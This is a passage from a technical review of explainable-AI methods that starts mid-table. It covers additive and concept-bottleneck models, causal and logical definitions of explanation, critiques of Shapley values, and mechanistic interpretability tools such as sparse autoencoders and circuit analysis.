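|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 45 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

The last column is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{total}})$. The table shows the model's whole calculation, which involves no sampling and no choice of baseline. However, a feature's contribution cannot depend on another feature unless the designer adds a term for the pair.

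The best-known case for such models comes from a 2015 study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Their additive model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. This was true of the data because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the model to choose which patients to send home would have included vulnerable people. Because asthma had its own term, doctors could see the problem and the researchers could remove the term, whereas a black box could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

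The term accurately described the model but was misleading about the disease, so readers needed medical knowledge to recognize the mistake. Suppressor variables can mislead readers of these models in a similar way, and readers usually have no such familiar fact to check them against.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Photographs and text do not come with meaningful columns, so a concept bottleneck model creates them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, as two steps:

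$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

A neural network $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into scores $c$ for named concepts. A simple function $\psi$, often a weighted sum, turns the scores into the answer $y$. The training data must include labels for both the concepts and the answers.

Suppose a model scores a knee X-ray 0.9 for "bone spurs" and 0.4 for "narrowed joint". It multiplies these scores by weights of 2 and 1 and adds them to get the severity, $2 \times 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2$. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a fault in the image can set its score to zero, and the severity falls to 0.4.

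According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards any useful information that the list of concepts does not cover. Designers can add a second channel to carry the rest, but that channel has no readable names.

The other problem is concept leakage, which occurs when a concept's score carries information not covered by its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A network might score articles about men's teams at 0.9 and women's teams at 0.8, and the second step might use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". The choice would then be attributed to "sports" in the explanation. This attribution would be numerically correct, and changing the score would have exactly the predicted effect, but an auditor looking for reliance on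 gender would see no sign of it.

Leakage happens because training rewards correct answers, and a score with decimals can carry extra information. One remedy is to train the second step on the true labels, which are only 0 or 1, so it never learns to use the decimals. But then the second step isn't trained on the first step's mistakes.

### Limiting what each part of a network receives

In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) want to keep neural networks but make them interpretable, and they propose two ways to do so. They judge methods by whether the explanations are fast, accurate, actionable, understandable and consistent.

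The first, InterpretCC, divides the features into groups that people understand and gives each group its own small network. For each input, a selection layer turns on only some of these networks. Easy inputs may need only one group, and the layer can select more for hard inputs, which is meant to protect accuracy. Swamy and colleagues say the explanation is accurate with "100% certainty" because the active networks receive only the features it lists.

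That guarantee does not cover how a small network combines its features. The selection layer may also use features that are missing from the explanation. If it used a postcode to choose between the network for income and the one for debts, the postcode could change the decision without appearing in the explanation.

The second route, I2MD, examines snapshots of a model during training. For a language model, researchers extract a map of the facts it has learned at each stage, compare the maps, and prepare extra training data for the weak areas. This could help developers, but it does not explain individual decisions, and the finished model is still a black box. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and that its accuracy depends on how broad the tests are.

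### Making deletion a fair test

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that neither post-hoc explanation nor interpretable models have been fruitful. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods and then debunking them, and interpretable networks are often only partly readable. For example, some networks use attention weights to combine information from different words. Earlier layers can mix the words before these weights apply, so a large weight on "good" may reflect the "not" in front of it. Many researchers had taken a large weight to mean that the word itself was important.

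The criticism is fair for networks with one readable layer but less convincing for models of tabular data. The paper calls simple models such as decision trees uncompetitive, but the credit contest is a counterexample, and the paper accepts Rudin's point that interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

One alternative it recommends is to build models whose explanations are easy to test. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) do this by training the model on texts with missing words, so that the inputs used in deletion tests are no longer unfamiliar to it. They leave half of each training batch unchanged and, in the other half, replace a random share of the words, from none to all, with a mask symbol.

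They did this with RoBERTa, a language model already trained to fill in masked words, on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall, although training took up to about twice as long and some runs on two artificial reasoning tasks failed to converge. A statistical test usually found no sign that the masked texts were unfamiliar to the model, though no such test can prove that they were familiar.

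The researchers could then measure faithfulness without retraining the model. They masked the top-ranked words, recomputed the explanation, masked more, and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall from masking random words. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. A negative number means the explanation did worse than random.

| Explanation method | Film reviews | Artificial reasoning task |
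|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one word at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Searching for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Gradient size is at a disadvantage here because it cannot distinguish words that support the answer from words that oppose it. The two masking methods have an advantage because they use the same operation as the test, and the last one searches directly for a high score. But this is less circular than it was for ordinary models, because the model has now learned to handle masking. A high score means that hiding these words really does damage this model's predictions.

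The explanation may not answer every question about importance. If a review contains "awful" twice, masking either copy alone may change nothing, so a method that masks one word at a time could give neither copy credit. The search can find that masking both matters. There is also no clean measurement of how much the special training improved the explanations, because the test is not valid on a model without that training.

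The method suits classifiers based on masked language models. Most chatbots instead predict the next word from the words before it, and Madsen and colleagues left that harder case to later work.

### An interpretable language model at larger scale

In February 2026, Guide Labs released a language model with eight billion parameters that combines masking with a concept layer. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any word it generates to the input, to human concepts and to training data. The model traces words to training data by searching for similar passages, which does not establish that those passages caused the output.

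Steerling learns by filling in masked words from the start of its training. It measures an input word's influence with integrated gradients, using the mask symbol as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word occur in its training, which never includes a blend of the two, although Madsen and colleagues say that the whole path is in line with what the model was trained on.

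For the concept layer, the company used AI to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with about 33,000 named concepts. Just before Steerling chooses a word, its internal state is a list of numbers, $h$. The concept layer splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the contribution of the named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is the contribution of a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score for each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so it splits into the same three parts. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

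The split is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues recognize that a large $\varepsilon$ would make the split useless, and they train the model to keep it small. Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. Because this figure includes the unnamed concepts, it does not measure how much of a prediction people can read. A single prediction can draw on 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, while Rudin cites research that people can handle about seven items at once.

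The concept names are also imperfect. An AI judge rated how well each sampled concept's name matched the words the concept promotes, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. To prevent leakage, the developers replaced some predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, but phased this out before the end. None of their four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage.

The next table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other open models, before and after training to follow instructions.

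| Model | Before (seven benchmarks) | After (six benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling is about 11% below the average of these five models and one other before instruction training, and 26% below the average of the five afterwards. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't show how much interpretability reduces performance.

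A better test is to train the same design with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this with smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power, and concluded that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale. This is encouraging, but the smallest models make the trend hard to interpret. The concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model, against 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a particular disadvantage, so performance seems to catch up faster with scale than it really does.

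Other evidence comes from much smaller models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several designs, including Steerling's, in language models with 4 to 10 million parameters and 623 concepts. Codebook features, which force a network to build its internal states from a fixed list of learned codes, also have results only for fairly small models, according to the survey of interpretable language models.

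Even if the concept layer worked perfectly, people could not follow how the rest of Steerling computes the concept scores. Its developers say their definition of interpretability does not require the whole model to be understandable. Steerling is therefore not interpretable in the way the three-rule list is, and it does not overturn the concession that Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, made about large language models. Rudin's advice still holds for a court or lender with a table of data, but a company that needs a large language model cannot yet follow it.

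## Causal and logical definitions of explanation

A company that has to keep its black-box model could still require explanations to meet an exact standard, but this would take a precise definition of a correct explanation, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left as an open problem. Karimi proposes to define a correct explanation in terms of cause and effect. Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues use logic instead, and define an explanation as a minimal set of facts about the input that guarantees the output. Both definitions are precise enough to expose errors in existing methods, but are often too hard to apply in full.

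### A causal model of a loan decision

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations stating how each variable gets its value from its causes. Suppose a lender scores applicants on salary and savings, both in thousands of pounds:

$$\text{salary}=U_1,\qquad \text{savings}=0.2\times\text{salary}+U_2,\qquad \text{score}=\text{salary}+2\times\text{savings}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 57. The background variables $U_1$ and $U_2$ stand for everything the equations leave out, such as the local job market or an inheritance. Karimi writes an SCM as $\langle \mathbf{U},\mathbf{V},\mathbf{F},P(\mathbf{U})\rangle$, where $\mathbf{U}$ contains the background variables, $\mathbf{V}$ the variables the equations determine, and $\mathbf{F}$ the equations, while $P(\mathbf{U})$ gives the probabilities of the background values.

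An applicant with a salary of 30 and savings of 10 scores 50, so the lender rejects the application. An SCM can be used to answer three kinds of question about such a case.

- An observational question asks which values tend to occur together. People with large savings usually earn more, so savings help to predict salary.
- An interventional question asks what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. The new value replaces that variable's equation, and the other equations stay as they are. If a relative gives the applicant £5,000, written $do(\text{savings}=15)$, the score rises to 60 but the salary stays at 30.
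- A counterfactual question asks what would have happened to this applicant if something had been different. Would a salary of 35 have led to approval? First infer the background value from the facts, $U_2 = 10 - 0.2\times 30 = 4$. Then set the salary to 35 and recompute. Savings become 11 and the score 57, so the answer is yes.

Causal recourse bases its advice to refused applicants on this last kind of calculation. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would hold savings at 10 and tell the applicant to earn 37, which is more than necessary. Ignoring side effects can also make the advice fail. If the lender also rewarded years in the same job, an applicant who changed jobs for a higher salary might end up with a lower score. In Karimi's example, getting a degree also makes a person older and changes their later salary, so nobody can follow advice to have a degree with everything else unchanged.

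### Two theorems and an assumption

Karimi sorts explanatory questions into six types, two each about the data, the model, and a decision. The data questions are what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate it. The model questions are how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The decision questions are why the model made the decision and why it would differ for another input. Karimi calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches the one the true structural causal model (SCM) gives.

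The first theorem states that the true SCM is enough to answer all six questions if the causes form no loops and there are no unmeasured common causes. This follows almost immediately from the definition of a correct answer as the one the true SCM gives.

The second theorem states that the true SCM is also necessary. Any model that differs from it in an equation or in the background probabilities must get at least one of the six questions wrong. The proof relies on the assumption that any two different models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The theorem then follows immediately, because an answer that differs from the true SCM's is wrong by definition.

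The argument therefore depends on the defence of the assumption. Karimi considers models that fit the same observations but have different causal arrows, and argues that an intervention on a reversed arrow will distinguish them. This defence does not cover models with the same arrows. Suppose someone measures the background variable $U_2$ in units twice as large. The savings equation becomes $0.2\times\text{salary}+2U_2'$, and the probabilities change to match. The new model differs from the old one in both respects named in the theorem, yet both give the same answer to every observational, interventional and counterfactual question about salary, savings and score. Only the question about the factors behind the data could distinguish them, and only if a correct answer had to reproduce the model's own notation. The assumption can still hold for a narrower class of models that excludes such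 pairs, but then the theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption.

Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to someone who wants complete answers to all six questions. The refused applicant may want to know only whether savings of 13.5 would have been enough. The lender can answer by running the scoring formula, which gives 57, without knowing how salary affects savings. Karimi accepts that how much causal knowledge is needed depends on the purpose, and that explanations based on correlations may be enough for finding patterns or biases.

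### The model's equations and the world's

In the loan example, the third equation is the lender's model, which the lender knows exactly and can test by changing any input. The second equation describes people's lives, and the lender has to estimate it. Karimi similarly assigns the question of why most successful applicants are male to the world's SCM, and questions about feature weights to the model's SCM. But the theorems refer to a single true SCM.

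For a neural network, the model's SCM contains the layers and the output, with the input as fixed background. An engineer who has the network's code and weights already has the full SCM, yet the network is still a black box. The sufficiency theorem therefore guarantees correct answers that people may be unable to follow. Karimi recognizes this problem and calls for causal abstraction, which groups many low-level variables into a few that people can understand. Researchers who study language models' internals are trying something similar.

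An SCM also does not determine which of its many facts an explanation should report. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) shows that existing explanation methods may fail to give causal explanations even when they have the SCM. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines explanation relative to the situations a person considers possible, so a good explanation depends on what that person does not yet know. Under this definition, some events have no explanation.

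### A target that is hard to reach

Karimi defends the theorems as describing an ideal. He compares the true SCM to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the features. Researchers can rarely build this classifier, but its error is the lowest that any classifier could achieve.

The comparison is helpful for causal claims about the model, because anyone with access can check a claimed effect by running the model. It is weaker for causal claims about the world. A classifier with an 8% error rate on a large labelled test set is at most about eight percentage points above the Bayes limit, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Data on past applicants do not provide a similar limit on how far a causal explanation is from the truth.

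In the loan example, if both background variables follow bell curves, a model in which savings raise salary can fit the salary and savings data as well as the original model does. Under that model, a higher salary would leave savings unchanged, so the applicant would need to earn 37 instead of 35. More records of the same kind could never show which advice was right.

Causal discovery, the attempt to infer causal structure from data, can be misled by a hidden common cause, which makes two variables look like cause and effect when neither affects the other. Finding the best causal graph is also computationally hard, and Karimi reports that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Experiments can settle some causal questions, but they aren't always possible. A lender, for example, cannot assign people salaries at random.

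Karimi argues that researchers should face this difficulty openly instead of producing more methods without a standard. Partial causal models could use what experts already know, and sensitivity analysis could show which conclusions depend on doubtful assumptions. This is a worthwhile improvement for recourse. A lender may not know how much a higher salary increases savings, but it can at least avoid telling people to both change jobs and keep their years of service.

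### A guarantee in place of a score

The logical approach avoids causal discovery by considering only the model. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which nothing can be dropped. For a model $f$ and an input $v$, a set $S$ guarantees the prediction if

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(v).$$

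Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a guarantor ($x_1$), or who have both a high income ($x_2$) and a clean credit record ($x_3$). An applicant with a guarantor, a low income and a clean record is the input $(1,0,1)$. The guarantor alone ensures approval, whereas the low income and clean record together do not, so $\{x_1\}$ is the only abductive explanation.

An input can have several abductive explanations. If the applicant also had a high income, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$ would each guarantee approval. Marques-Silva's group calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise.

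When a lender's model refuses an applicant with no guarantor, a low income and a clean record, the explanation is the missing guarantor together with the low income. Changing either one would reverse the decision. This explanation is true of the model, doesn't require choosing a baseline, and would serve well as the reasons in a refusal notice.

### Shapley values of irrelevant features

For the approved applicant, Shapley values give a different picture. The table assumes that all eight possible inputs are equally likely.

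| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor: yes | Yes | 5/12 |
| High income: no | No | −1/12 |
| Clean record: yes | No | 1/24 |

The low income gets a negative value because it lowers the chance of approval when the guarantor is still unknown. The chance falls from 5/8 to 1/2 if income becomes known first, and from 3/4 to 1/2 if only the clean record is already known. Once the guarantor is known, income makes no difference. The average change over the six possible orders is −1/12.

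To check how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, computed exact Shapley values for all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, at all 16 inputs of each function. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero value for at least one input. In about 62%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input.

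These percentages count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for about 10% of the roughly one million inputs across all the functions. Most of these functions don't resemble trained models. Classifiers that the researchers trained on six small benchmark datasets are better evidence, and the share of their inputs with a misplaced feature ranged from 3% to 59%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the ranking can be wrong for functions with any number of variables.

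A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model that returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it returns 1.5 if $x_2=1$ and −0.5 if $x_2=0$. At the input $(1,1)$, $x_1=1$ alone guarantees the output, but the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel out.

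### What the counterexamples refute

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. They reply, correctly, that popularity cannot establish rigour. The discoveries may also rest on later measurements, as in the diabetes study.

A better defence is that Shapley values measure something different from logical relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate this defence in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* and reply that irrelevant features never appear in a minimal set of changes that reverses a prediction, so assigning them importance misleads people. For the approved applicant, only losing the guarantor would reverse the decision, and improving the low income would change nothing.

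But an applicant who fears that the guarantor may withdraw has good reason to care about their low income, because without the guarantor it would lead to a refusal. Income's Shapley value of −1/12 partly reflects this. Early papers on Shapley explanations said that any feature with no influence on the prediction would receive a contribution of zero. Income has no influence on this applicant's approval while the guarantor remains, but it does influence the model's average output over other possible applicants. The counterexamples therefore refute the common reading of SHAP that a feature with a larger score did more to secure this decision, but they do not show that the Shapley calculation fails to measure changes in the average output.

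### Repaired scores

Marques-Silva's group wants to keep the Shapley value and blames the quantity that SHAP divides among the features. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the expected output with a simpler quantity, which is 1 if a set of features is sufficient to guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, just as theories of voting power credit a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

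For the approved applicant, the repaired scores are 1 for the guarantor and 0 for each of the other two features. If the applicant also had a high income, the scores would be 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 for each of the others. Irrelevant features always get a score of zero.

The repaired scores no longer show whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. A set of facts that leads to approval in 99.9% of cases counts as 0, the same as no facts at all. For a model with numerical outputs, someone must also decide how large a change matters, which is another setting for users to justify.

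Checking whether a set guarantees the prediction can take too long for a complex model, so the group's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results are accurate about the data but may not be about the model. For example, if nobody else in the sample has an applicant's exact income, that income alone will appear to guarantee the decision. Users can treat similar incomes as equal, but the result then depends on how similar they have to be.

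Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring their similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same features in the same order). The average score was 0.84 on a dataset with four features, at most 0.43 on those with 14 or more, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is fair for the datasets with more features. The disagreement does not show which ranking is more useful.

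### Why exact explanations are hard to compute

The basic procedure for finding an abductive explanation starts with all features fixed and releases them one at a time. If the features that are still fixed guarantee the prediction, the released feature stays free. Otherwise, it is fixed again. When several explanations exist, the order of release determines which one the procedure finds.

Each step requires proving that no possible input breaks the guarantee. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that such questions are NP-complete. No known algorithm answers all of them in manageable time as the network grows, and most computer scientists think none exists.

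Deciding whether a feature is relevant can be even harder, because it involves searching for a suitable set and checking that set against every input. This is easy for decision trees, but *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that it is NP-hard even for some very simple classifiers. For those classifiers, any score that singles out exactly the irrelevant features must also be hard to compute. Repairing the definition of SHAP therefore does not remove the computational difficulty, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) finds that its repaired versions are at least as hard to compute as the original.

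Researchers have made progress by accepting explanations that may include unnecessary pixels. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit on how much a group of pixels could reduce the winning class's lead, and releases the group if that class would still lead. The pixels have to be checked together, because two pixels can each be safe to release alone but not as a pair. The limits are cautious, so the remaining pixels guarantee the prediction, but some may be unnecessary. An exact solver, VERIX+, can then remove some of these. The table compares this combination with VERIX+ alone on networks that recognize handwritten digits and traffic signs.

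| Network | Pixels fixed, VERIX+ alone | Seconds | Pixels fixed, with FAME | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 114 | 34 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 9 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 138 |

Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for ResNet-2B, a network that classifies small colour photographs, and believe they were the first to do so for such a complex design. Exact methods alone cannot handle this network, even though it is tiny compared with current language models.

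A person would have to make sense of a list of 114 or more of the 784 pixels in a digit image. The guarantee is also narrow, since it holds only if each of the other pixels changes by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. An image altered so slightly looks almost the same, so the explanation shows which pixels keep the answer stable under faint noise, but not what makes the image a seven instead of a one.

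### Inputs that cannot occur

Without such a limit, "whatever values the other features take" includes inputs that could never exist. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), for example, lets each free feature take any value in its interval, independently of the others. For a photograph, most of these combinations are noise. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that abductive explanations implicitly treat all inputs as possible and equally likely.

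Which combinations of features are possible affects the central distinction between relevant and irrelevant features. Suppose a lender offers a new deal to anyone who has a mortgage and owns a home. For a customer with both, the logical explanation contains both facts, because a mortgage without a home would lead to a refusal. But if every mortgage holder owns a home, the mortgage alone guarantees the offer, so home ownership becomes irrelevant even though the model is the same.

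Excluding impossible inputs requires knowledge of the world, which the logical approach had seemed to avoid. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) observes that many methods that advise people on what to change ignore causal links between inputs because the true causal model is hard to obtain. A lender can improve on this without the whole causal model by adding one condition that excludes inputs listing a mortgage but no home. But nobody can write a complete list of such conditions for photographs.

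## Explaining large language models from their internals and their own words

Exact guarantees are not feasible for networks as large as language models, but researchers can instead study a model's internal activity or read the reasoning it writes before answering. Both approaches seem to avoid the main weakness of feature attribution, because an internal mechanism is part of the computation rather than an outside summary of it, and anyone can read written reasoning. But tests of both have found several of the same faults as in earlier methods.

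### Finding features inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies the parts of a trained network to work out the algorithm it has learned. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Any one text involves only a few of these concepts, so they rarely interfere with each other.

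A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version. From an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the autoencoder computes a long list of strengths $z_j$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j$, where each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a learned direction. Training minimizes

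$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes the sum of the strengths, so the autoencoder tends to use fewer directions at once.

Suppose a text produces the activations $(3,4)$. The directions $(1,0)$ at strength 3 and $(0,1)$ at strength 4 rebuild this vector exactly, with a penalty of $7\lambda$. The single direction $(0.6,0.8)$ at strength 5 also does, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. If such texts are common, training will favour the single direction. But the network may use $(1,0)$ for "London" and $(0,1)$ for "rain", in which case the autoencoder has learned a "rain in London" feature that the network does not use. The autoencoder's objective rewards a short description of the activations, which may not be the one the network uses.

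### Tracing circuits and intervening on them

Even correct features would not explain a model's behaviour by themselves. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, features describe activations in isolation, while behaviour comes from components interacting across layers. Researchers therefore look for circuits, small parts of the network that carry out a particular task. They usually find circuits by disabling or altering one component at a time and recording how the output changes.

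Researchers can then test a claim about what a component does. Given "Ann and Bob met, and Ann gave a book to", a language model should continue with "Bob". One proposed algorithm determines whether the first or second name is the giver, then outputs the other name. Suppose they think they have found the activations that store the giver's position. They run the model on another sentence, "Carl and Dora met, and Dora gave a book to", copy those activations, and paste them into the run on the Ann and Bob sentence. If the claim is right, the model will now treat the second name as the giver and answer "Ann".

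Neither sentence would normally produce that answer, so a correct prediction is good evidence. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

Attribution methods also change inputs and measure the effect on outputs, but they compress the results into one number per feature, and models that behave in opposite ways can get the same numbers. A claimed mechanism predicts a particular output for each swap, so a swap can show that the claim is wrong. The pasted activations also come from a real run of the model, so researchers don't have to invent a value for a missing feature. The combination of old and new activations may still never occur naturally, and the swap could then activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

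### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the randomization tests of saliency maps to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature's readability by having a language model describe what activated it and then use the description to judge which words in new examples activated it.

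The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the gap between them was wider for small models. Scores were close to chance only in a control condition, where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been correct. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a feature can respond reliably to one word. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The readability score missed this difference because it only measures whether people can describe a feature, and they can describe features that the network never learned.

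Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. Recovery depended heavily on the design. The fourth recovered 43%, and when all directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9% while the others recovered almost none.

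For real language models, where nobody knows the true directions, the team compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
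| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these versions was less random than it sounds, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. That leaves considerable room for learning. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction orthogonal to its starting one. The results are better evidence against the four measures than against everything autoencoders find.

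### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can meet the field's standards. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations that assigned different logic gates to its neurons. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not yield a single explanation either. With two algorithms, they found 159 places where one or the other fitted every intervention perfectly.

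These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Some of the 85 circuits may be the same circuit with a few unnecessary connections, and XOR has only four input combinations on which an interpretation could fail. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

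These explanations conflict even though the network stays the same, whereas feature rankings are unstable because retraining produces a different model. In larger models, the circuits researchers find also depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes circuits that changed substantially when equivalent examples or paraphrased prompts replaced the originals, and proposes methods with stability guarantees.

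Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That may satisfy an engineer who wants to switch a behaviour off, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses.

### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction precisely defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The internal states of the two must map to each other so that intervening on a state in one has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding state in the other. Researchers often learn this mapping by training it to make the effects match.

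Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this definition is too permissive if the mapping can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
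- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

A complicated mapping can do the computation itself. If a layer still contains the whole sentence, the mapping can compute who gave the book and then produce activations that make the later layers output the desired name.

The team tested this on completing sentences about two people. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The proof does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a mapping from limited data, but the researchers measured accuracy on examples not used in training.

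Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, did not have this problem. They came close to perfect accuracy only on the trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Requiring linear mappings therefore makes the test informative again, but only if networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences clearly do. The lack of examples in large models is limited reassurance, because most researchers have searched with linear mappings, which would miss them.

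### Judging methods by their usefulness

If these tests cannot show that an explanation is true, researchers can still test whether it helps with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and simulated a researcher who starts with five standard kinds of probe. They then added probes based on autoencoder features and had the simulated researcher use validation data to choose the best method for each task.

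The extra probes did not improve average performance, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early gains repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

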